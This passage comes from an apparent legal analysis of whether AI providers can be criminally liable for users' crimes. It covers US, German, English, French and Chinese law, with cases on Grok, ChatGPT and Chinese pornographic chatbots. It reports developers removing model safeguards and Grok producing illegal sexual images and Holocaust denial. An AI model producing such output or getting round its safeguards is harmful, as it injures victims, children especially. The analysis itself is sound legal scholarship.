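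A prosecutor could use the German idea of adoption to help prove that a company committed the prohibited act. Section 186 of the German Criminal Code covers asserting and spreading a claim, and the civil orders against xAI and Google forbid the same two acts, so the prosecutor could borrow the reasoning in those orders about who made the statement. The prosecutor would still need a human defendant with the required intent.

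Defamation law may also weaken Jonathan Hall's argument that nobody publishes a chatbot's replies if only the user reads them. In *Walters* and *Starbuck*, the claimants treated the company as the publisher and the user as its audience, and neither court rejected that approach. If a criminal court accepted the same approach, a terrorist message to a single user might count as published. Hall's other objection, that nobody at the company intended the message, would still apply.

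The *Roommates* test is less useful. A company can lose its immunity if it materially contributes to illegal content, but that contribution doesn't show that anyone there had the state of mind that secondary liability requires.

Liability without fault cannot extend to serious crimes. A court can fairly order Google to stop repeating a false accusation that nobody at Google intended, because obeying is a small burden and the order involves no finding of guilt. Punishing Google for the accusation itself would be much harder to justify. German law makes this distinction even within civil cases. The publishers did not have to prove fault to get their injunction, but a court may fine Google or detain its managers for breaking it only if they were at fault. Liability in *Moffatt* did require a lack of reasonable care, but most crimes of speech require far more fault than that.

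Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must eventually prove that particular people at Google who were responsible for the statements knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This is the most demanding test in these cases and the closest to criminal law. It won't be enough to show that Google's system wrote the statements, or that the company as a whole had received his letters.

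## What a provider must know or intend to be guilty of a crime

To win damages, Robby Starbuck needs evidence of what particular people at Google knew. A prosecutor who charged an AI provider over its users' crimes would need the same kind of evidence, and would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. In the United States, the prosecutor would usually also have to show a more culpable state of mind than knowledge. American prosecutors have hardly ever brought such charges against AI companies, so lawyers there mostly reason from cases about websites, parcels, cars and dogs. Chinese courts have gone further, imprisoning the people behind two AI services.

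### Backpage and FedEx

Just Security explains the American test by contrasting two companies that both had plenty of reason to know criminals were using them.

Backpage, a classified-advertising site, was the leading place to advertise prostitution online. Its managers escaped pimping charges in California in 2016, but in 2018 the US Justice Department seized the site and charged seven people who had created or run it. One of the main charges was under the Travel Act, which in this context requires an intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. Violating the Act is technically a separate offence, not a form of secondary liability, but it requires much the same intent as aiding and abetting.

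The indictment alleged that the site's staff did much more than tolerate advertisements for prostitution. According to the indictment, they removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements and published the rest, and they coached advertisers on wording that would pass the site's own moderation. They also capped the number of reports they sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and tried to win Craigslist's customers when that competitor closed its adult section. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues. In 2023 a jury convicted three other officers. It convicted one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, only of money laundering and could not agree on most of the other counts against him.

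FedEx delivered drugs for online pharmacies that sold them to customers who had filled out a questionnaire but had no valid prescription. Prosecutors charged the company in 2014 with distributing controlled substances and conspiring to do so. They said that two federal agencies and Congress had warned FedEx, that senior managers knew prescriptions based on a questionnaire were invalid, and that the company kept delivering after learning that some pharmacies' owners had been arrested or convicted. Its competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial in 2016, and the government dropped the case four days later. The judge had doubted whether prosecutors could prove that FedEx intended anyone to distribute drugs illegally. He had also asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who were in regular contact with the company and had never told it to stop.

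Just Security suggests that three differences explain the results. Backpage's staff helped with the details of individual advertisements, while FedEx only delivered packages. Backpage's help was useful mainly to people breaking the law, whereas FedEx treated the pharmacies like its other customers. Backpage also built its business around prostitution, while the pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's business.

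These factors are sensible, but two cases are weak support for them. The government dropped its case against FedEx and never explained why, so no court ruled on whether a company that ignores that many warnings is guilty. If the agents had even once written "stop shipping for these people", the trial might have ended differently.

An ordinary chatbot resembles FedEx on all three points, while a nudification tool whose maker advertises it for undressing classmates resembles Backpage. Grok is harder to place. xAI promoted adult content and wrote a system prompt allowing it. Those were deliberate product choices, but adult content is mostly lawful. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the company wanted people to make the unlawful pictures, or designed a feature around them.

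### Why indifference is not enough

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered whether a company is liable if it knows about wrongdoing and does too little to stop it. The relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a statute that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids and abets it. They said the companies had known for years that the group used their services to recruit. The Court ruled unanimously against the relatives. It held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and that a company does not participate in an attack by offering the attackers the same service as everyone else.

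*Taamneh* is a civil case, but the Court drew its test from criminal law, so a prosecutor is unlikely to get an easier one. The Court took the same approach in 2025, when it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided the dealers who supply drug cartels. It held that the gun makers had not participated in the dealers' crimes just by continuing to sell through the usual channels while knowing that some dealers broke the law.

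In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Court held that someone who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of it has the necessary intent, even if he would have preferred it to go differently. But it left a gap in the rule by declining to say whether a gun shop owner is guilty if he sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". A provider would be in roughly the same position if its staff could see that a particular customer was making CSAM and kept his subscription running. *Taamneh* would help the provider much less there, because that case concerned general knowledge about millions of users.

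The Justice Department has signalled that it doesn't plan to test these limits. In his August 2025 speech on digital assets, Matthew Galeotti said that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. He added that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that someone who contributes to an open-source project is not liable unless he specifically intends to help someone commit a crime. Just Security reads this as making federal charges against AI developers unlikely without clear evidence of criminal intent. That seems right for now, but the speech does not have the force of law, and the next head of the Criminal Division could take a different position. It also has no effect on state prosecutors, one of whom is already investigating OpenAI.

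### Recklessness

A prosecutor can avoid having to prove purpose by charging the provider with directly committing an offence that requires only recklessness. In practice, this mostly applies to cases in which somebody has died.

The best-known prosecution of a manufacturer followed a 1978 crash in Indiana, in which a vehicle hit a Ford Pinto from behind, the Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and three teenagers died. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives knew the tank was dangerous and chose to save money. Ford faced a maximum fine of only $30,000, so the trial was mainly about whether a design decision could make a manufacturer a criminal. The court accepted that it could, but a jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

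Arizona prosecutors decided in March 2019 not to charge Uber, whose self-driving test car had killed the pedestrian in Tempe. That November, federal accident investigators reported that the car's software had repeatedly misclassified the woman, that Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and that the company's attention to safety was inadequate. The decision shows that a prosecutor may consider corporate carelessness well short of a crime, at least when there is a distracted driver to charge instead.

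In *People v. Knoller*, the dog case, three courts disagreed about how much risk Knoller had to be aware of to be guilty of murder. The trial judge thought she had to know there was a high probability that somebody would die. The Court of Appeal thought it was enough that she consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury. The California Supreme Court chose a standard between the two, requiring her to be aware that she was endangering a human life. People had told Knoller that the dogs had killed livestock and advised her to muzzle them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them.

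According to Just Security, an AI developer would need to behave about that badly to be guilty. It would have to receive repeated, credible warnings that its model was contributing to a specific and serious harm, and then decide against feasible, widely used safeguards. General awareness that people misuse chatbots would not be enough.

The allegations in *Raine* come closest to such facts. If OpenAI's software flagged 377 of one boy's messages for self-harm, it produced many warnings about a specific person. But Knoller heard her warnings herself, and a flag that no employee reads makes nobody aware of the danger. Whether such a flag can count against the company depends on how the law attributes knowledge to companies.

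Proof of recklessness is also less useful against providers of images, because the Take It Down Act requires knowing publication and US law on CSAM mostly requires knowledge too. A prosecutor who could clearly prove that a company was reckless about fake nudes would therefore have no federal offence of that kind to charge.

### How a company becomes guilty through its staff

American law makes it fairly easy to convict a company of a crime committed by an employee. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the railroad and its assistant traffic manager faced charges of paying illegal rebates to a favoured shipper. The company argued that it could not be guilty of what one employee had done. The Supreme Court replied that a corporation can act only through its agents, and that courts can punish it for their crimes. An employee's offence counts as the company's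 if he committed it within the scope of his job and at least partly to benefit his employer. He does not have to be senior, so a product manager who deliberately tuned an image tool to attract people making illegal pictures could make an AI company guilty.

It is more doubtful whether a court can add up what several innocent employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed this for a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. If one clerk knew about the withdrawals and another knew the rule, the bank was treated as knowing both. AI companies divide knowledge in much the same way, since a safety team reads the reports of abuse while an engineering team decides what the model will refuse. But other American courts have been wary of the idea, particularly for offences that require more than knowledge. Combining what employees knew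 may establish that the company had the required knowledge, but it is hard to see how it could establish an intent that none of them had.

Just Security raises the possibility that courts will one day treat an AI agent like an employee and ask whether it acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. The *New York Central* rule would be hard to apply to an AI agent because the rule attributes an employee's guilt to the employer, and software has no guilt.

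For offences with a mental element, English courts have traditionally attributed to a company only the state of mind of its "directing mind and will", usually the board and a few top executives. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop charged a customer full price for washing powder after running out of packs at the reduced price on its poster. The branch manager had failed to check. The House of Lords held that he was too junior to count as Tesco, so the company could blame him as "another person" and avoid conviction. The rule favours big companies because their directors are less involved in day-to-day operations.

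Parliament has since made it easier to convict companies. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends this rule to offences in general. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, so the head of an AI company's image division would probably qualify, but a content moderator would not. The prosecution must still prove that the manager personally committed the offence, with whatever intent or knowledge it requires, so the reform doesn't help when no senior manager did.

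### The Passau study of German law

Germany does not hold companies criminally liable, so the question there is whether the people behind a model can go to prison. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined this question for child sexual abuse material. Two computer scientists wrote a realistic scenario in which a user obtains a model, asks it for such an image and gets one. They listed about a dozen features that could vary, including how the developer releases the model and whether it has filters. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars then separately analysed the variations under the German Criminal Code. The computer scientists compared the answers, and the lawyers discussed their differences until they agreed.

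In the basic scenario, a developer trains a general-purpose image model with state-of-the-art precautions and releases it for download. A user in Germany runs it on his own computer and deliberately requests CSAM. The user is the main offender because he starts the generation. The person legally responsible for the model could at most be guilty of aiding him by providing the means. Negligence is not enough, since the offence requires intent.

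A supporter's intent is easier to prove than in America, because conditional intent is enough. The prosecution must show that the developer accepted that somebody would make CSAM, not that he wanted it. Most of the features in the study matter as evidence on this point:

- *Filters.* If precautions meet the state of the art and bring the risk down to a tolerable level, a charge of assistance is unlikely to succeed. Missing or outdated ones suggest that the developer accepted the risk. For a model that people download, what matters is the state of the art on the day the user downloads it. For a hosted service, the question arises again with every request.
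- *Hosting.* A company that runs the model itself may see what people do with it. It can also improve the filters or shut the service down, which makes it harder to explain why it did neither.
- *Nudity.* Advertising a model for nude images helps to prove intent when other circumstances suggest misuse. If its stated purpose is CSAM, as with some add-ons on the dark web, intent is obvious.
- *Terms of service.* A clause forbidding CSAM is no protection, and may show that the company saw the danger coming.
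- *Expertise.* A layman might sincerely trust that nobody would misuse his model. An experienced AI developer will find that hard to claim.
- *Changes by others.* If a third party has retrained the model, suspicion falls mainly on whoever modified it last, though the original developer is not necessarily safe.

Storing, sharing or selling what users make can lead to further offences. A company can store illegal images without being criminally liable until it actually knows about them, and then it must remove or block them without delay. If staff knowingly let users share CSAM through the service, they may be supporting its distribution. If they knowingly sell a collection of users' output that contains CSAM, they are distributing it themselves as main offenders. Moving the servers abroad would offer little protection, because German law allows prosecution of some CSAM offences even if neither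 the crime nor anyone involved has a connection with Germany.

A company's terms of service can count against it even when they forbid CSAM, because the ban shows that the company foresaw the risk. A company that also works hard to prevent CSAM, for example with filters, has not accepted that risk, but if it does nothing beyond the ban, the prosecutor has only acceptance left to prove. In the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*, Steffen Herbold, who led the research, applied similar reasoning to Grok. He doubted that limiting image generation to paying users was enough when Grok's safeguards were so easy to get around.

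The study probably describes how far German liability could extend more than how courts would usually rule. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is reluctant to treat everyday professional conduct as assisting a crime. A supplier who thinks it only possible that a customer will commit a crime is normally not guilty unless the risk was so high that he was effectively backing someone recognisably inclined to commit it. Unlike the maker of a nudification tool, the maker of a general-purpose model could rely heavily on this rule.

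Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might disagree with them, and that a conviction would require a willing prosecutor and willing judges. They recall that in 1998, when the internet industry was also new, a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a suspended two-year sentence because customers could reach CSAM through the company's internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year, but legislation did not settle providers' position until 2007. The researchers also wrote that they knew of no pending criminal proceedings against a provider of generative AI, but a court in Shanghai had already sentenced two people.

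### AlienChat

AlienChat was a Chinese app whose users paid to talk to AI companions. Its developers connected it to foreign language models and released it in June 2023. Police detained two of the people behind the app in April 2024, after a user complained. By then it had about 116,000 registered users, some 24,000 of whom had paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan (about $500,000).

The charge concerned written conversations, not images. Pornography is illegal in China even if it involves only adults, and producing or disseminating it for profit is a serious offence. In most Western countries, the same conversations between adults and a chatbot would not have been a crime.

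Police experts examined a random sample of 12,495 chats by 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene. Those chats came from 141 of the 150 users, so if the sample was representative, more than nine in ten paying users had at least one obscene chat. The sample did not include the roughly 92,000 users who never paid.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both defendants of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The court relied mainly on the system prompts, which it took as proof of intent. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the prompts contained phrases such as "explicit sexual content is allowed" and told the model it could ignore morality, ethics and law. The court also found that the developers had reviewed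 only the characters' background descriptions, not the conversations, and had promoted popular characters with rankings and rewards.

According to Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*, the court also accepted evidence that the defendants had repeatedly revised the prompts to make sexual conversations run more smoothly, and that the model would not have kept producing obscene text without these revisions. It held that, as people in the industry, the defendants knew about China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require a security assessment, and had ignored them.

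The defence disputed nearly all of this. Zhou Xiaoyang, who represented the main defendant, said his client had wanted livelier and more emotionally satisfying companions, not pornography, and that the app was already running when the rules came out. He also argued that the foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*. He said that users had steered the conversations and that nobody else saw them. He asked the appeal court to hear AI experts and to test whether the same prompts would necessarily produce obscene replies.

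Whether the prompts necessarily led to obscene replies was probably the wrong question, because hardly any prompt guarantees a particular reply. A better experiment would run the same conversations many times with and without the developers' instructions and compare how often the result was obscene. Zhou would have a strong point about causation if removing the instructions lowered the share only from 29% to 25%, but none if it fell to 2%. Either way, the prompts would be good evidence of what the developers wanted, since people do not usually write by accident that explicit sexual content is allowed.

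Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, made the more basic objection that the developers had at most helped users produce the material, and that it was odd to convict helpers when nobody had charged the users. That would be close to a complete defence in Germany or England, where a private conversation of this kind isn't a crime, so nobody can be guilty of helping with it. The Shanghai court avoided this problem by treating the developers as the producers, relying on the 2023 rules, which give providers the responsibility of a content producer. By using a definition from an administrative regulation to decide who had committed a crime, the court skipped the question of whether the developers made the text or only made it likely.

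The alleged offence changed at each stage of the case. Police detained the main defendant for producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved his arrest for producing and disseminating it, then charged him only with disseminating it. The trial court convicted him of producing it. After hearings in January and May, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court gave its final judgment on 3 December 2026. It found both defendants guilty of producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and left their sentences unchanged, according to 刘's Beijing News report, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* (2026). The defence lawyer gave the same account to 扬子晚报, whose report, *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), also sets out the findings at trial.

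News reports on the day did not include the appeal court's reasons for changing the offence. Chinese law lists producing and disseminating in the same article with the same penalties, which explains why the sentences could stay the same. The trial court had accepted that one-to-one chats did not count as dissemination. If the appeal court decided that a service disseminates a text by showing it to the user who asked for it, every chatbot reply is a publication. Jonathan Hall assumed the opposite about terrorist chatbots in Britain. The appeal court may instead have meant something narrower, such as the rankings that steered users towards particular characters.

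### The Zhejiang convictions

While the AlienChat appeal was pending, a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, convicted six people in a similar case. 新浪财经's *游戏大厂前员工开发色情聊天AI获刑* (2026) reported the convictions in September, and 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) gives the fullest account.

The leader, Zheng, had been a senior AI programmer at a large games company. He came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in July 2024 and decided to make money from one of his own. He and five others disabled an existing model's restrictions on sexual content, and in January 2025 they launched a service on a foreign platform. Users paid to chat with characters and could spend credits on pictures. The service made more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones before police arrested the group that September. Experts examined 12,500 of the still images and judged more than 9,000 obscene. They also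 examined all the animated images and judged more than 5,000 obscene. The sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Nobody appealed, so the judgment is final.

Zheng's group argued, as AlienChat's lawyers did, that the users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users could choose only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. It therefore found a direct causal link between the defendants' conduct and the obscene pictures. This is nearly the opposite of the English rule about free and informed choices in *Kennedy*.

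On these facts, the conviction is easier to defend than AlienChat's. At least 72% of the sampled still images were obscene, Zheng had set out to copy a pornographic product, and nobody could plausibly say the group was selling companionship. All of Just Security's factors would count against the group. Yet the six defendants earned only about $24,000, a small fraction of AlienChat's takings, and some received more than twice the sentence of AlienChat's junior defendant.

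Zhu Zhanglin, the judge responsible for the case, warned against measuring guilt only by the number of files. Chinese sentencing in obscenity cases depends heavily on quantity, and an AI system can make thousands of pictures with very little effort. Zhu said courts should make allowance for this, and distinguish material made in bulk from material made on request, and public circulation from closed conversations. But in Zhu's view, "technological neutrality" does not protect developers who remove a model's safeguards themselves.

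In both Chinese cases, the courts found that the developers had written the instructions that led to the illegal output. Neither case therefore shows what would happen to a provider that tried to prevent such output and partly failed.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI is a much harder case for the prosecution because nobody accuses the company of wanting ChatGPT to help with a shooting. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder and attempted murder, and more than 200 AI messages became part of the evidence. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that his office was investigating whether OpenAI was also criminally responsible.

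Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's criminal investigation into OpenAI is based on a theory of secondary liability. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). At his press conference, he conceded that investigating a language model's possible guilt took his office into "uncharted territory" (Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*).

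Florida juries may convict someone of aiding a crime only if he consciously intended the crime to happen and did or said something meant to help. A human adviser who knew what the gunman planned and answered his questions might well have had that intent. But ChatGPT isn't a person, so for OpenAI to be guilty, one of its employees must have had that intent. There is no public sign that any employee knew about the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT before the shooting.

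The state's demands for documents suggest that prosecutors understand this. They asked for two years of OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its policies on reporting crimes to the police, charts of its senior managers on three dates, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT. These records could show who was supposed to notice a dangerous user and whether the company had decided to ignore the danger. Such evidence would fit a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence better than a charge of aiding a murder. In Florida, culpable negligence requires a reckless disregard for human life. To prove manslaughter, prosecutors would have to answer the objection that the gunman's own decision caused the deaths, and show that OpenAI had behaved far worse than Ford or Uber.

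OpenAI denies any responsibility. A spokeswoman told Schneider (*Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, 2026) that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, had not encouraged anything illegal, and that the company had volunteered information to the police. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). The fact that information is public does not by itself excuse providing it. A friend who knows about a planned burglary and tells the burglar when the house will be empty is guilty even if the owner mentioned his holiday online. The friend's guilt depends on his knowledge of the burglary, so OpenAI's best defence is that nobody there knew about the shooting.

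Eugene Volokh told Central Florida Public Media (2026) that Uthmeier would have difficulty if he brought charges. He also asked how much people want AI tools to monitor them and guess whether they are planning crimes. A prosecution based on what OpenAI should have noticed would push every provider to monitor more, but one based on what its staff actually noticed might lead providers to monitor less, because employees who never read flagged conversations can't testify about their contents.

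The investigation was still open in September, when Uthmeier proposed new penalties for chatbot companies (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*), and no criminal charge against OpenAI has been reported. Florida's civil case, in which the state doesn't have to prove that anybody intended a murder, is further along. The state sued OpenAI on 1 June and is now asking the court to stop the company's development work (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*).

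### The Paris investigation of X, xAI and Musk

French prosecutors began investigating X in January 2025 on suspicion that it had manipulated its recommendation algorithms. They widened the investigation after Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection, and again in January 2026 because of the sexualised images. In February police searched X's offices in Paris, and prosecutors asked Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to attend voluntary interviews in April. The case has since become a judicial investigation, led by an investigating judge instead of the prosecutors.

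The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM, spreading sexual deepfakes, and denying crimes against humanity, as well as offences involving data. The theory of liability therefore varies. For CSAM, the users would be the main offenders and the company or its managers their accomplices. For Grok's public posts, the judge could treat X or xAI as the publisher.

French law requires less than American law to convict an accomplice. The Penal Code covers anyone who knowingly gives help that makes a crime easier to prepare or commit, and prosecutors need not show that the accomplice wanted the crime to succeed. A manager who knew that Grok was producing illegal images of children and kept the feature running might meet that description, though *Taamneh* would probably protect him in the United States. Knowledge should also be easier to prove than in Florida, because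 the images were public, the press was writing about them, and French authorities had complained in the first days of January. The dispute is therefore likely to be about what xAI's managers did next and how quickly.

The Holocaust denial is a harder case because nobody at xAI is known to have wanted Grok to write it. Grok's replies appear as soon as it writes them, so a French court might treat them like a live broadcast and hold the author responsible, but it is hard to say who the author is.

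A French or foreign company can itself be guilty, but only of an offence that its governing bodies or representatives committed on its behalf. This is narrower than the *New York Central* rule and helps explain the interest in Musk and Yaccarino personally.

X denies wrongdoing and says the investigation is politically motivated. Musk called the search of X's offices a political attack. No court has convicted anyone in the case or ruled on whether Grok's output was criminal. The investigating judge can place suspects under formal investigation if there is serious or consistent evidence against them, and must eventually decide whether to send them for trial or close the case.

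## Whether punishing users is enough, and the laws aimed at tools

Police are arresting users while investigators in Paris and Florida decide whether to charge companies. In its July 2026 complaint against Terry Harwood, quoted by Techdirt, xAI says it had suspended 52,222 accounts so far that year and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), leading to at least 244 arrests.

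That is one arrest for about every 214 suspended accounts. The real share of offenders arrested may be higher, because one person can open several accounts, some users may have broken xAI's rules without committing a crime, and an investigation that starts in May may not produce an arrest by July. It may also be lower, because the figures leave out offenders xAI failed to notice and some of the 244 people arrested may be innocent.

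### What the reports are worth

Oregon's allegation that fewer than a tenth of xAI's reports were usable at first concerns an earlier year, so it doesn't contradict the company's figures for 2026. Those reports, which numbered more than 135,000, were from 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), which summarises data that NCMEC gave Congress. NCMEC first raised the problem with xAI's staff and then had to go to X Corp., which runs the social network X. After X Corp. intervened, xAI sent all its past reports again with more information about the users, including their locations.

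Writing for xAI to Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Fernández (2026) describes a prompt response by the company. He says xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January, and that every report since the start of 2026 has contained the fuller information. NCMEC agreed in August that the reports were much better, but the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) says only that most of them now include a location.

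So Oregon's allegation looks accurate for 2025, but it is not evidence about the reports that led to the 244 arrests. One allegation from 2026 is harder to reconcile with Fernández's letter, because xAI sent its allegedly incomplete report about the Wyoming woman's stepfather in February, after it had supposedly fixed the problem.

xAI's own totals are also difficult to reconcile. Fernández wrote on 22 April that the company had already made more than 127,000 reports in 2026, yet the complaint three months later gave 73,604 for the year. A running total cannot fall, so xAI must have been counting different things, perhaps different products or different kinds of report. If the April figure is the right one to use, there was one arrest for more than 500 reports.

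The number of reports can differ from the number of offenders. If the resubmission covered all the reports from 2025, xAI had made nearly five for each user. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports connected with generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, but 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned public web content before using it to train models. Amazon later had people review its 1,098,047 detections and found that 99.6% were false alarms (Amazon, 2026). Even the 4,376 genuine ones were files that Amazon had found online, not pictures that somebody had asked its AI to make.

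NCMEC classified only about 7,000 of the 2025 reports as involving users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. Another 30,000 concerned users who uploaded a file and tried to generate CSAM from it with a prompt. According to Stanford CIS (2026), the public mistakenly believed for six months that Amazon's reports from the first half of 2025 represented hundreds of thousands of AI-generated images. A legislator who relied on headlines from that period would have badly misjudged what users were doing.

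### Whether arrests deter anyone

xAI's figures show that it detects some offenders and that police act on some of its reports. They can't show how many people decided not to offend because they were afraid of arrest. To estimate that, a researcher would need to know how often users attempted to make illegal images before and after they heard about arrests, and whether xAI had changed its detection software in between.

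By Fernández's figures, xAI's reports rose from about 370 a day in 2025 to more than 1,100 a day in early 2026, but this may be partly because the company was looking harder. A fall would be just as hard to interpret, since some users might have given up while others downloaded a model that nobody monitors. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. If so, Hugh Nelson's 18-year prison sentence probably did less to deter others than doubling the number of arrests would.

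Other figures from 2026 suggest that the problem is growing despite the prosecutions. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated CSAM images in the first half of the year. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compares this with 4,512 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate had nearly tripled. The IWF counts only the images its analysts find and assess, so part of the increase could be due to a change in where they look.

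Children are also making more reports themselves. A British service that helps them remove sexual images received 420 reports in the same six months from children who believed the pictures were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software. Neither count shows what would have happened without any arrests.

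### Why users are hard to catch

In a typical American case, a provider reports a user to NCMEC, which works out where he is and passes the report to the local police. The police ask his internet company who was using the IP address, then search his home for the device. Without a location, the report may never reach the right police force. US law doesn't require companies to look for CSAM, and Senator Grassley notes that it doesn't specify what a report must contain. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Invoke AI made 2,838 reports in 2025, and none contained usable location information.

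Users can also hide their addresses or open accounts under false names, as Harwood allegedly did. Police then depend on whatever else the provider has kept, such as payment details and the prompts. This weakens the argument that the law should punish only users, because the provider is often the main source of evidence, and a law that never holds it responsible gives it little reason to keep good records.

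A suspect who lives abroad may be beyond the reach of the victim's police. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and not every country bans sexual images of children who do not exist. But international operations can succeed. Europol announced in February 2025 that police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people in Operation Cumberland. The main suspect, a Danish man, allegedly sold access to AI-generated CSAM through a website. Police had a seller and his customers to investigate, which they don't have when a stranger makes one picture and deletes his account.

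Many offenders are children themselves. Morgan Dorfman, a mother in Pennsylvania, told Silverman that a boy at her daughter's school had allegedly used an AI app to make sexualised videos of her daughter and four other girls. She said the authorities charged him with harassment and offered him a diversion programme, which usually lets someone avoid a conviction by completing certain requirements. That may well be the right way to treat a teenager, but he is unlikely to face the long sentences given in the adult cases. In Germany, a child under 14 can't be guilty of a crime. If the app had blocked the videos, it would have protected all five girls without anyone having to prosecute a child.

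Users who run a model on their own computers are the hardest to catch. Steven Anderegg allegedly did so, and came to the authorities' attention only because Meta reported messages he had sent on Instagram. If a user never shares his images, companies have nothing to report. If he shares them, the company that finds them may not realise they are AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had labelled just over 11,000.

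NCMEC also counts more than 275 children whom investigators identified as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life. That gives police a short list of suspects once they identify the child, but a child may find it very hard to report someone she lives with.

### Laws that reach back to the tool

Legislatures can respond by prohibiting the tool or by requiring its provider to control it, as they already do for other crimes. English law, for example, has long punished making or keeping equipment designed for counterfeiting, though ordinary printers remain legal even if some people forge banknotes with them. One maker of counterfeiting equipment may supply many forgers, so stopping the maker can prevent more crime than arresting one customer. The same is largely true of someone who makes an AI add-on for producing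 CSAM.

Britain has created a criminal offence of this kind. Minnesota and the European Union rely on civil or administrative penalties, and Florida's attorney general has made a proposal that is not yet law.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate CSAM. The maximum sentence is five years, half the maximum for making the images. The prosecution does not have to prove that anybody used the tool or that the defendant wanted a particular picture. The guilty purpose is mostly part of the definition of the tool, which somebody must have made or adapted to produce CSAM. bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) treated the ban as current law in October. A government spokesperson quoted in InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми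 у 2026 році вже* (2026) said the ban covers models that can reproduce the appearance of real children.

The Act also deals with a problem that had discouraged safety testing. A tester who asks a model for CSAM and gets it has made CSAM. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorise chosen AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the IWF, to carry out these tests under strict conditions. The provision also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It protects only authorised testers, so a student who runs the same test at home still risks prosecution. It does not require companies to test their models, although the children's charity NSPCC had wanted testing to be compulsory.

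Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the law firms suing xAI on behalf of the Tennessee teenagers, describes Minnesota's law as a ban on apps that let users create explicit deepfakes. As introduced in 2025, the bill barred anyone who owned or controlled a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a photograph of an identifiable person, meaning add realistic intimate parts that the original did not show. It did not require proof that the owner knew about the picture or intended it, and its definition made no exception for people who consented. The bill set civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use and also let the person in the picture sue.

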